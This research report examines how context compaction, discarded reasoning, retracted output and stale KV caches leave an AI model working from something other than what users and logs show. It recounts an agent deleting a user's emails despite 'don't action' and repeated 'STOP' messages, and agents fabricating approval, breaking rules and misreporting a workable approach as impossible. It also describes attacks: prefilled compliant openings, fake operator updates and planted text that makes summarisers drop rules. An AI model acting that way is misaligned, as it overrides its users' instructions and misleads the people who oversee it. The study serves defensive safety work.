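The drop for GPT-5.4 is large, but the experiment covered only three papers, with two runs of each per method. It also deleted reasoning just before a summary, which may have a different effect from deleting it at every new message. Some models may write more of their reasons in visible messages and files, where they remain available for the summary, but the experiment didn't test this. Salle and colleagues caution that a compaction method that works for one model may not work for another.

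Differences in the tasks and scoring may explain why Opus 4.6 got this result on PaperBench even though it was one of the two models affected by the Claude Code bug. PaperBench gives an agent a fixed goal and lets it reread its own files, while a Claude Code user may change direction several times in a session. PaperBench also scores only the finished code, so an agent can repeat work and choose the wrong tools, which would annoy a user, and still get the same score.

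### Who can see the removal

Users see the same messages whether or not the server keeps the earlier reasoning. Developers who use closed models also have the same encrypted blocks in their saved history either way. As with other removed blocks, they can tell from the server's response whether the reasoning was removed. Anthropic reports how many turns its clearing setting affected and how many tokens it removed. OpenAI reports whether the model used reasoning from all turns or only the current one, and has a specific code for reasoning dropped because it came from an earlier turn. Neither report shows what the missing reasoning contained.

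DeepSeek's interface returns reasoning as plain text, which makes a log easier to misread. In the meeting-room example, the log would contain the set-up day, followed by an explanation that mentioned only the station. A reader, or a monitor working from the developer's log, might conclude that the model hid its real reason, when the server had removed that reason before the model answered. The provider can check what the model received if it kept the input for each call.

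During the Claude Code bug, the earlier messages and tool calls stayed in the conversation unchanged, and users could scroll back through them. But the model was choosing its next step without the reasoning behind its earlier steps.

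## Long histories replaced by summaries

Compaction removes old reasoning and also replaces earlier questions, answers and tool results with a summary. Agents that work for hours depend on compaction because one task can produce more text than the context window holds. The user can usually still scroll up to the original instruction.

Side constraints are especially vulnerable to compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for standing user instructions about how an agent may do a task, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm". Losing a constraint doesn't change the task's goal, so the agent can carry on smoothly and give no sign that anything is missing.

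### How compaction works

Let *H* be the history, ℓ(*H*) its length in tokens and *L* the model's context limit. Wang and colleagues describe the process as follows.

1. The system checks the length of the history as the session grows. It starts compaction when ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*, where α is a fraction that the developer sets.
2. A compactor *C*, usually a language model, receives *H* and a prompt asking for a summary.
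3. The summary *C*(*H*) takes the place of *H*. Some systems also keep the latest messages word for word.
4. The next message *x* arrives, and the model answers from *C*(*H*) followed by *x*, where it would otherwise have had *H* followed by *x*.

When the new history grows long, the cycle repeats, and the compactor writes the second summary partly from the first.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets α to 0.9 by default in its testing tool Inspect. Other systems use a fixed number of tokens. AWS's *Compaction* lists a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000 for Claude models on Amazon's cloud.

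The compactor's prompt specifies what to look for. Anthropic's default prompt, as Wang and colleagues reproduce it, covers anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention constraints. The prompt in Pi, an open-source harness for coding agents, has seven headings, including one for constraints and preferences. Either way, the summary is short. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries of 100,000-token histories were between about 350 and 860 tokens long, and summaries of 10,000-token histories were nearly the same length.

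### Who can read the summary

Users rarely see the summary, though some harnesses announce that compaction has happened. Developers can read the summaries that Claude writes on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains how to replace the default prompt if those summaries leave out something important. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, which it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so developers cannot check whether the item contains a user's instruction.

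OpenAI may also keep some of the original messages beside the encrypted item. In March 2026, a user in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quoted documentation that described one form of OpenAI's compaction as keeping all user messages word for word, which would preserve any instruction the user had typed. According to the current documentation, the result "can also include retained items", which is a weaker guarantee. Developers can check those items for the instruction.

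A monitor that reads the developer's saved messages may see the full history, including instructions that are no longer in the model's context. If the agent breaks one of those instructions, it will appear to everyone but the provider to have ignored it, unless the log records what each summary left out.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of an agent that was going through her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the same workflow had worked well for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages.

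Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to delete more. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This is her own diagnosis, not the result of a forensic investigation, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. Yue was not certain that it was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted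 all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something".

A lost instruction would explain why the agent began deleting. It is a weaker explanation for why the agent continued after Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, since those came after the compaction. The harness may have held the messages until the model finished its current work, or the model may have received them and carried on. The chat shows when Yue sent the messages but not when they entered the model's context.

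### The experiment based on the incident

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. They gave an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history with Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. A script then told the agent to continue, using one of five wordings that gave no permission to delete anything. The researchers used all five wordings on each of 20 compacted sessions, producing 100 continued sessions.

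| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions and dropped it in the other 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions used only 20 different summaries, five of which kept the constraint.

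The third row is more worrying because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, even though the researchers had put the constraint in the first message after the summary. In one session, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. A summary can also change the task itself, and adding the constraint back does not correct that. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the summary turned the user's request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

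### How many constraints survive

The same researchers then built a larger test, ConPACT. They inserted one of 15 constraints into a long chat, a tool-using agent's session or a research agent's session, compacted the history, and had a language model judge whether the constraint was still there. In the main test, the constraint appeared once, in the first user message. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints.

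The average covers very different results. Two of the methods write no summary, and both lost almost every constraint. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes tokens that a small model rates as unimportant. Among the open-weight models that wrote summaries, the best result was 36%. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, kept 98% in research sessions with Pi's prompt but only 6.7% in long chats with the same prompt.

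When gpt-oss summarised tool-using sessions with Pi's prompt, it kept 36% of constraints from the start of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. People tend to give standing instructions at the start, where retention was lowest. Labelling a constraint as important raised retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison.

A constraint can vanish without changing what the model does, because the model might have behaved that way anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked the model questions with two possible answers, one of which obeyed the constraint. They calculated effective retention as

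ER = (*c*_comp − *c*_none) / (*c*_top − *c*_none).

Here *c*_comp is the share of obedient answers after compaction, *c*_none is the share when the model has the full history but never had the constraint, and *c*_top is the share when the constraint stands right after the summary, just before the question. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.90. Then

ER = (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

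Compliance of 60% means that only a quarter of the constraint's possible effect is left, because the model would have reached 50% with no constraint. The best open-weight compactor in the study scored a similar 0.28 on the tool-using sessions.

Effective retention compares compaction with an ideal placement of the constraint rather than with the full history. On those tool-using sessions, gpt-oss obeyed in 61% of cases after the best compaction, 65% with the full history, and 98% with the constraint just before the question. Keeping the full history would have helped little because the constraint was then some 100,000 tokens back. Two smaller models obeyed more often after compaction than with the full history.

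The damage from compaction was much clearer when gpt-oss could write freely and call tools instead of choosing between two answers. It complied with the constraint in 73% of cases with the full history, 32% after compaction, and 28% when it had never received the constraint. This test used only six of the constraints, but it is closer to how agents work.

### The effect of the summariser

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) studied rules that an organisation might give an agent, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent received a rule, worked through other tasks and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for a violation, so the main result did not depend on a model's judgement. Chen ran 1,323 episodes across seven models and seven conditions.

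No model violated the rule when the full history contained it. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The rate was 47% when the agents never received a rule.

Chen then sorted compacted sessions from five of the models by whether the rule was still in the context. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it remained and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Some of these sessions contained text planted to make the summariser omit the rule, which shows that outsiders can manipulate a summary if they can get text into the history.

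Sessions in which the rule survived might also have differed in other ways, so Chen gave GLM-5.1 two versions of one summary. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which an agent had to repair a live service. The agent rolled the service back when the summary left out the instruction not to, but when the summary included that instruction, the same model reported the problem and asked for authorisation.

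Chen also had models continue from one another's summaries. The table gives the violation rate for each combination, with 15 sessions in each.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but not when it worked from those of the other two models. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The effect of the summariser is well supported, but the agent matters too, since with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate was 93% for one agent and 33% for another. An agent that does well in testing can do badly after a switch to a different summariser, perhaps a cheaper one.

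Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of rules against actions models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database, by only 6. Models learn those refusals in training, so they do not need the rule in their context.

The increase in violations also depended on where the rule was placed. Three models showed no increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. The increase was 50 points for a user's instruction, 45 for a memory entry and 33 for a rule that arrived in a tool result. After the incident, according to Windows Central, Yue's agent told her that it had saved the approval rule in its memory. Saving it there helps only if the harness excludes the memory from compaction or reloads it afterwards.

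Chen's compaction was deliberately aggressive. In a separate test, cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%, so the 30% figure applies more to very short summaries than to longer ones. However, Chen's main test compacted each history only once. After four rounds of compaction, the violation rate reached 78%.

The two studies suggest that shortening a history can remove constraints even when nothing is rewritten, if the constraints are in the part that is cut. A method that keeps only the latest messages, without rewriting them, lost nearly every constraint in ConPACT and led to more violations than any of the other three methods that Chen compared. The one method with no violations kept the oldest messages, which included the rule. Shah and Kathrotia interpret the evidence differently, as a sign that constraints disappear because compactors rewrite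 the history, not because they shorten it.

### Why benchmarks hide the loss

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, whose experiment with discarded reasoning appears in the previous section, also counted the rules missing from summaries. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The first message tells the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted an average of 1.93.

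Once a summary drops a rule, the next summariser has nothing to restore it from, so losses build up. Part of the rise may also reflect which models were left in the count. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often when the threshold was low, and its summaries also omitted the most rules, 2.73 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 on average and never lost all three.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, from which a language model extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in ConPACT. The two figures measure different things. The coding constraints came from users' actual work and still applied when the harness compacted the session. Wang and colleagues placed a constraint once at the start of a very long history, sometimes made by joining many separate conversations. Their 17% is useful for comparing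 compactors under difficult conditions, but it does not estimate how often everyday instructions are lost.

In the coding sessions, whether an instruction survived summarization depended on its type. Summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch.

More frequent compaction had little effect on most benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, yet its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were also stable. More frequent compaction did lower GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one of the three benchmarks, from about 0.60 to 0.38.

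The features of PaperBench that can hide the loss of reasoning, such as a fixed goal and files the agent can reread, also explain most of this. However, a rule against using the internet isn't recorded in the code, so if the summary omits it, the agent can't find it anywhere else. The finished program can still pass its tests even if the agent broke the rule.

Salle and colleagues could not show that agents cheated on ProgramBench because they had lost the rules. When agents in their runs broke the rules, they had started before the first compaction. Cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule is probably less likely to repeat it in a summary.

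### Summaries that add false conclusions

A compactor can also add things to the context that were never in the history. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe one such case, from a session with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model whose reasoning they could read. The agent had worked out how to do exactly what its user wanted, but had stated the decision only in its reasoning. Pi then compacted the session without showing the reasoning to the summariser. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and told the user, wrongly, that the original approach was impossible.

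The researchers repeatedly restarted the session from just before compaction. The agent kept to its plan in 15 of 15 runs without compaction, 13 of 35 with Pi's default summary, and 24 of 35 with their own method, which keeps all user messages and all of the agent's visible text word for word. All these runs come from a single session, so the figures may not carry over to other work.

In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the summariser wrote flatly that the approach could not work. Some agents then treated this as their own finding. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way to do it. An investigator who took that literally would search the log for a check that never happened. Several agents, however, went back to the code and recovered the plan despite the false statement.

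*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in the summary. After compaction, an agent cannot tell which entries record tool output and which are the summariser's guesses. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original history and deleting those without support. This removes false additions but cannot restore a constraint that the summary left out.

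### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Wang and colleagues tried the obvious first step, asking the summariser to keep every constraint. When they added this request to Anthropic's prompt, retention in long chats rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another, but most constraints still disappeared.

Storing the constraints separately works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting constraint to a list. After compaction, the harness added the list to the end of the summary.

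| Type of session | Constraints in the summary | Constraints on the separate list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 12% | 94% | 54% | 96% |
| Research | 5% | 95% | 54% | 96% |
| Long chat | 1% | 90% | 54% | 93% |

The extra work took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history, and far less in sessions with few user messages. It required no change to the main model or the compactor.

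Chen's version, called constraint pinning, copies the rule word for word back into the context after every compaction. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. To check whether the agents were just refusing too much, Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The agents completed 99% of these with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

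Both methods depend on recognising a constraint. Pinning needs a rule that the harness can quote, so it misses expectations the user never stated. The extractor reads only user messages, so it misses rules in documents or tool results. It was weakest on constraints about which actions an agent may take, the kind Yue had set, but it still caught 88% of them. The extractor adds new constraints and skips duplicates, so removing a rule the user has withdrawn would take a further step.

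Pinning works less well against false claims of authority. When Chen inserted a recent message posing as a policy update from the operator, the violation rate with pinning rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no message in the conversation could override lowered the rate only to 10%. The model receives both the rule and the false update as text and has no reliable way to tell which one comes from the operator.

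A constraint in the model's context is only an instruction, which the model can break, as the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes did. The delete tool ran as soon as the agent called it. If the harness had held each deletion until the user approved it, losing the instruction could not have led to an unapproved deletion.

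## Output that is retracted after it is generated

Retracted output disappears from the user's screen, but it may stay in the model's context, and the model may continue from it. Compaction usually has the opposite effect, since users can often still scroll up to text that is no longer in the model's context.

Developers can train a model to withdraw its own text. A filter outside the model can remove an answer that the user is already reading. A user or a harness can roll a session back to an earlier point, dropping everything after it. All three remove text from the transcript, but not necessarily from the working context.

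### A model that takes back its own words

A language model normally cannot delete a token it has produced, and once it has begun a harmful answer, it tends to continue. Attackers exploit this by getting the model to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that". *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a special token called RESET. The model can output this token after a bad start and begin its answer again. When the answer is complete, the server discards everything up to and including the last RESET and returns the rest.

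In the paper's short example, a user requests a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. A model trained without the new token writes the manifesto. The model trained to backtrack writes "Sure," and then the new token, RESET. The user sees only what comes after RESET, where the model says it isn't sure it understands the question and asks the user to explain it in a non-violent way.

The reply looks like the model's direct response to the request. However, "Sure," was still in the context window when the model wrote it, and Zhang and colleagues note that the discarded text can help the model produce a safer answer. Call the request *x*, the discarded opening *u* and the reply *y*. The model drew its reply from

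*p*(*y* | *x*, *u*, RESET),

and not from *p*(*y* | *x*), which describes a model that answers straight away. The user could have received the same words by either route, so the total probability of seeing them is

*P*(user sees *y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) + Σ *p*(*u*, RESET | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *u*, RESET), summed over *u*,

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that the model writes *y* at once and never resets. Suppose a model refuses immediately in half of its runs, and in the other half starts to comply, resets and then refuses. Users see a refusal every time, and nothing in their transcripts separates the two kinds of run.

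Developers who use such a model through an API don't receive the opening either. The provider's server has it, and so does any monitor that reads the output before the server discards the opening. If the application builds its next request from the reply it received, the opening is also missing from the model's context on the next turn. The visible conversation can then be enough to predict the second reply, although it wasn't enough to predict the first.

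### Training the model to reset

The training data pairs each prompt *x* with a safe response *y*⁺ and an unsafe response *y*⁻. A safety classifier checks openings of random length from the unsafe response until it finds one that is unsafe. This opening, *u*, has to be long enough to contain something recognisably harmful but short enough that the model learns to reset early.

In the first stage, the researchers minimise this loss, where E is an average over the training examples:

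loss = −E[log *p*(RESET, *y*⁺ | *x*, *u*)] − E[log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*)].

The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely when its context already contains the unsafe opening. The second trains it to give the safe answer immediately. The unsafe opening appears only to the right of the bar, as context. The loss masks it, so training never rewards the model for producing it. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write unsafe openings.

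This stage had little effect by itself. Llama-3-8B, one of the two models in the study, then reset on only 0.2% of harmful prompts, and Gemma-2-2B on 2.4%. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the other. There were two kinds of pair:

- the unsafe opening, RESET and the safe response, preferred to the full unsafe response;
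- the full safe response, preferred to an opening of that response followed by RESET and the unsafe response.

The two responses in each pair begin with the same words. The probabilities of those shared words cancel out in DPO's comparison, so the training acts on whether the model then continues or resets. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues left out pairs that would discourage the model from resetting a safe opening and writing another safe answer, though they mention such pairs as an option.

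### What resetting achieved and what it cost

The researchers tested the models on 1,033 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers without backtracking | Unsafe answers with backtracking | Prompts on which the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.3% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The models without backtracking had only the first kind of training, on ordinary safe answers. Adding ordinary DPO hardly changed their results (5.2% and 10.8%), so the improvement comes from backtracking. Scores on a general helpfulness test stayed about the same.

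Llama reset on half of the prompts, but without backtracking it gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary. In one example, a user asks for a tutorial on spreading fake news, and the model declines, resets and declines again at greater length. A reset is therefore weak evidence that the discarded text was harmful.

On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the server produced about 12% less usable text in the same time. Slightly lowering the score that the model gives to RESET removed most of the delay and lost output with little change in safety, but lowering it a lot doubled the rate of unsafe answers. The model hardly ever reset in ordinary conversations.

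Backtracking helped most when someone tried repeatedly or wrote the start of the answer for the model. With ten random attempts per prompt, Llama gave at least one unsafe answer on 66% of prompts without backtracking and on 16% with it. When attackers wrote a compliant opening for the model's answer, they succeeded in 85.0% of cases without backtracking and in 2.6% with it. Other attacks worked better against backtracking, and one that uses long, elaborate prompts still succeeded in 37% of cases.

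### Withdrawing part of an answer

Resetting discards the whole response, even when a model has written several pages of good code and only one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) taught models to replace only the offending passage. After writing the passage, the model outputs a marker, copies the passage word for word, outputs a second marker and writes a replacement. The user gets the replacement, but the model's context contains the harmful passage twice. The markers can name the policy that the passage violates, so a provider can make one kind of correction less frequent or turn it off, for example for a researcher testing a model's medical knowledge.

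In the test, the model had to continue 100 answers that began well and turned harmful partway through. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary training, 45% with a resetting method and 9% with BSAFE. The test suits BSAFE, since the researchers built it in the same form as their training data.

*BSAFE* tested general ability only on mathematics problems, where scores held up. But a later paper by some of the same researchers found that, on ordinary chat requests, a judge model preferred a normally trained model's answers to those of a model trained on BSAFE's data 71.8% of the time.

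The later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), replaced the copying with a shorter command. The model names the type of violation and outputs an instruction to go back by *X* tokens. Software then deletes the last *X* tokens from the user's stream and shows what the model writes next. A small buffer lets it do this almost in real time. But the deleted passage stays in the KV cache, so the model still has it in context while writing the rest of the answer.

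The researchers first trained the model on good answers into which they had inserted a harmful passage, so they knew exactly which point the model should return to. In a second stage, the model wrote its own answers, and a separate critic model checked them and set the reward.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Removed a harmful passage and continued well | +1.0 |
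| Removed a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Removed a passage that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Left a harmful passage in place | −1.0 |

The penalty for removing harmless text discourages the unnecessary resets seen in the earlier method. But the first two rows carry the same reward, so a model gains nothing by avoiding a harmful passage if it can reliably remove one afterwards.

On harmful requests drawn from a collection of chats, attacks succeeded 24% to 28% of the time against normally trained models and 1% or 2% of the time against the new models. General ability was unchanged. When the researchers prevented one of the new models from outputting its backtracking commands, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the normally trained version. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model withdrawing text, and a smaller part from its writing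 less harmful text to begin with. Blocking the commands may disrupt a model that has learned to rely on them, so 18% is a rough guide to how often it starts a harmful answer.

### Filters that remove displayed text

In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's chatbot saw answers disappear. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot typed out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and suggested talking about something else. The same happened with human rights violations in Xinjiang. The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan's legal status disappear seconds after the chatbot finished it. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an article on censorship in Chinese chatbots, describes a test in which DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates. When the letters "Liu" appeared, the start of the dissident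 Liu Xiaobo's name, the entire list disappeared, including the scientists.

The most likely cause is a filter that checks the text as the model produces it. If the model itself were avoiding the subject, it probably would not have written several paragraphs first. The saved conversation may contain only the apology, so people who saw the answer can have better evidence of what happened. Several of these reports exist because someone saw the answer before it was removed.

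DeepSeek has not documented whether its app includes the withdrawn answer in the next request. If the user asks "Why did you stop?", the model may receive its original answer, the apology that replaced it, or neither, and the user's screen would look the same in all three cases. If the model receives the apology, the chat template will label it as the model's own words, and the model will probably try to justify a refusal it never wrote.

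Anthropic's newer models run with classifiers that can stop an answer partway. When this happens, the developer receives a notice of refusal and should discard any partial text, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*. The developer can also arrange for another model to take over the request. What that model receives depends on how the application makes the request.

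| Type of retry | What happens to the partial text | What the second model works from |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with streaming | It stays in the response | The request and the partial text |
| Automatic, without streaming | Anthropic leaves it out of the response | The request alone |
| Written by the developer | The developer has it and can drop it | The request, plus the partial text if the developer adds it |

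With streaming, the server sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The application already has part of the answer when the filter acts, so Anthropic retracts nothing and lets the second model continue from there, without the first model's reasoning. Without streaming, the partial text never leaves the server, and the second model starts over. The same request can therefore produce two different working contexts depending on the streaming setting, which most developers would think only affects display.

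Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that, after some refusals, a developer's own retry code can include the unfinished answer in the request to a second model, which then continues where the first stopped. A log that kept only the finished text would attribute the opening to the wrong model. When Anthropic retries automatically, the response marks where the second model takes over.

If there is no retry, the developer has to remove or reword the user's message that triggered the filter, or clear the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that the refusals will otherwise continue. Afterward, the model's context contains neither the original request nor the unfinished answer, but the user may remember both and refer to them.

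Claude's own apps show the user a notice when another model has taken over. The original request can stay in the conversation, and Anthropic says it may trigger the filter again if the user switches back to the first model. The developer documentation does not cover what the apps do with a half-written answer.

### Rollbacks that leave the cache behind

People often reject a step that an agent proposes. Many harnesses can then return the session to an earlier point by deleting the rejected branch of steps from the saved messages. Zhang and Yang (2026) showed in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that the model may keep working from the deleted branch.

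Deleted text can still affect a model's output through the KV cache. Some applications keep one cache for the whole session and feed the model only new tokens. If such an application deletes a branch from its messages but leaves the cache unchanged, the model still uses keys and values computed from that branch in the next step.

Zhang and Yang tested this with an agent that had to deliver a confidential file. Its instructions named "finance-desk" as the approved recipient. In a tentative branch, a retrieved document, a tool result or a user's message then named a different recipient, "red-canary". The application rejected and deleted the branch, then prompted the agent to choose the recipient and deliver the file. Zhang and Yang used three wordings for each of the three sources, from a neutral statement to an order, and tested seven open-weight models, for a total of 63 cases.

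| Condition | Deliveries to red-canary |
|---|---|
| Branch deleted from the messages, cache kept | 25 of 63 |
| Branch deleted, cache rebuilt from the remaining messages | 0 of 63 |
| Branch deleted, whole session processed again from the start | 0 of 63 |
| Branch left in the messages, session processed from the start | 25 of 63 |

The first two conditions differed only in the cache. The model received the same new tokens in both, and they did not include red-canary in any of the 63 cases. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. The same 25 cases failed in the first and last rows, so deleting the branch while keeping the cache had the same effect on the model's decision as leaving the branch in the text.

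A kept cache is also longer than a rebuilt one, and the extra length alone might have changed the outcome. To test this, Zhang and Yang overwrote the name red-canary in the branch with neutral words of the same length. None of the 25 failures recurred.

Let *T* be the saved messages after the rollback, *f* the final instruction, *K*_old the kept cache and *K*_new the rebuilt one. The log contains *T* and *f* in both cases, but in the 25 failures the most probable recipient under

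*p*(*y* | *K*_old, *f*)

is red-canary, and under

*p*(*y* | *K*_new, *f*)

it is finance-desk. The log can match every message that the application believes it has sent and still not be sufficient for predicting the next action.

The models differed widely. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B chose the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. Phi-4, Seed-OSS-36B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had the same leftovers in their caches but always kept to the approved recipient, as they did when the branch was in the text. Model size does not explain the differences, because Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model tested separately, failed in all nine cases. The order to use red-canary was only somewhat more effective than the neutral statement, with 10 failures out of 21 compared with 7.

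Official rollback features did not help. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, can return a session to a saved checkpoint. Zhang and Yang used this feature with five of the models and confirmed that the rolled-back branch was gone from LangGraph's records. The agents still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases. LangGraph had restored the messages as designed, but it doesn't control the cache.

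The researchers also told the model to ignore anything from a rejected branch. This reduced failures from 25 of 45 to 14 but made no difference to GLM-4-9B. Nothing in the cache marks the branch as rejected, so the model cannot identify which content to ignore.

### When caching is safe

Most large services avoid this problem by reusing stored keys and values only where they match the incoming request. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, do this, so they don't use a deleted branch even if its data is still in memory. An application can therefore roll back safely by sending such a server the full, edited conversation.

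The risk arises when an application keeps a session's cache and extends it without comparing it with the current messages. Hugging Face's Transformers library documents this method for multi-turn conversations, and Zhang and Yang reproduced the failure using it. llama.cpp also keeps a cache for each session, but compares it with the new request and drops whatever no longer matches. It becomes unsafe if an application saves the cache before a rollback and reloads it afterwards. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown.

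Zhang and Yang found three repairs, each of which removed every failure. The application can rebuild the cache from the remaining messages, cut it back to its length before the branch, or restore a copy saved at that point. All three affect only one session. Emptying the server's entire cache also works but slows down everyone else. For a server with 64 users, they estimate that emptying the entire cache causes a total delay of about 6.5 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for rebuilding one session.

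Users, developers and monitors who read messages cannot see the leftover state. Only someone with access to the stored cache, or to a record of how the application handled it, can confirm that it was there. In this experiment, the log would contain a clue, because the name red-canary appears in the agent's action and nowhere before it. If the rejected branch had steered the agent towards one of two recipients already listed in the instructions, the log would contain no sign of outside influence.

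### Keeping the evidence

Retraction has a safety benefit. With RESET, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell by more than two thirds, and users never received the instructions or threats that the model had begun to write. The benefit is smaller when a product displays the text before removing it, because the user can read it quickly or take a screenshot.

Retraction hides how often a model starts to write harmful text from anyone who reads only the final answers. A safety team that read only what users received from the 2026 backtracking model would find a failure rate of 1%. It would not learn that the rate rises to 18% without the backtracking commands, so it could not judge how much the model's safety depends on them. This matters if an attacker finds a way to suppress the commands, or if a company runs the model with software that does not carry them out and so shows users the harmful passages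 in full.

The obvious solution is to log the retracted text and hide it only from the user. This is technically simple for the provider, whose software must process the text to remove it. A developer can log only the text that has left the provider's server. The main objection is that the log would become a collection of the model's most dangerous output, possibly mixed with personal data, so the provider would have to restrict access and delete the records after a time.

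A smaller record could note only that a retraction took place, along with its length and the type of violation. The commands in the 2026 method already include this information. When a filter stops an answer, Anthropic reports how many tokens the first model produced, even when it withholds the text. Such figures help reveal sudden changes but are hard to interpret alone. Zhang and colleagues' models often reset harmless text, and a simple count would include the refused fake-news tutorial among the harmful answers that the model caught. Someone would still need to read a sample of the retracted text.

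Developers can likewise keep rejected branches in the log and label them as rejected. An investigator who searched for red-canary would then find the document or tool result that introduced it. To tell whether that branch could still have influenced the delivery, the investigator would also need to know what happened to the cache.

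## Instructions and memories added without being shown

A product can also put text into the model's context that never appears on the user's screen, and this text can be much longer than the user's question. *Transparency & Trust*, an unofficial analysis of Claude Code, counted a system prompt of 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, 73 pieces of tool description, 50 types of reminder and a memory file of up to 200 lines.

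### What products add

| Text | Who writes it | When it enters | Who can usually read it, besides the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions | The provider in its own apps, the developer in others | Before the first message | The developer, or everyone if the author publishes it |
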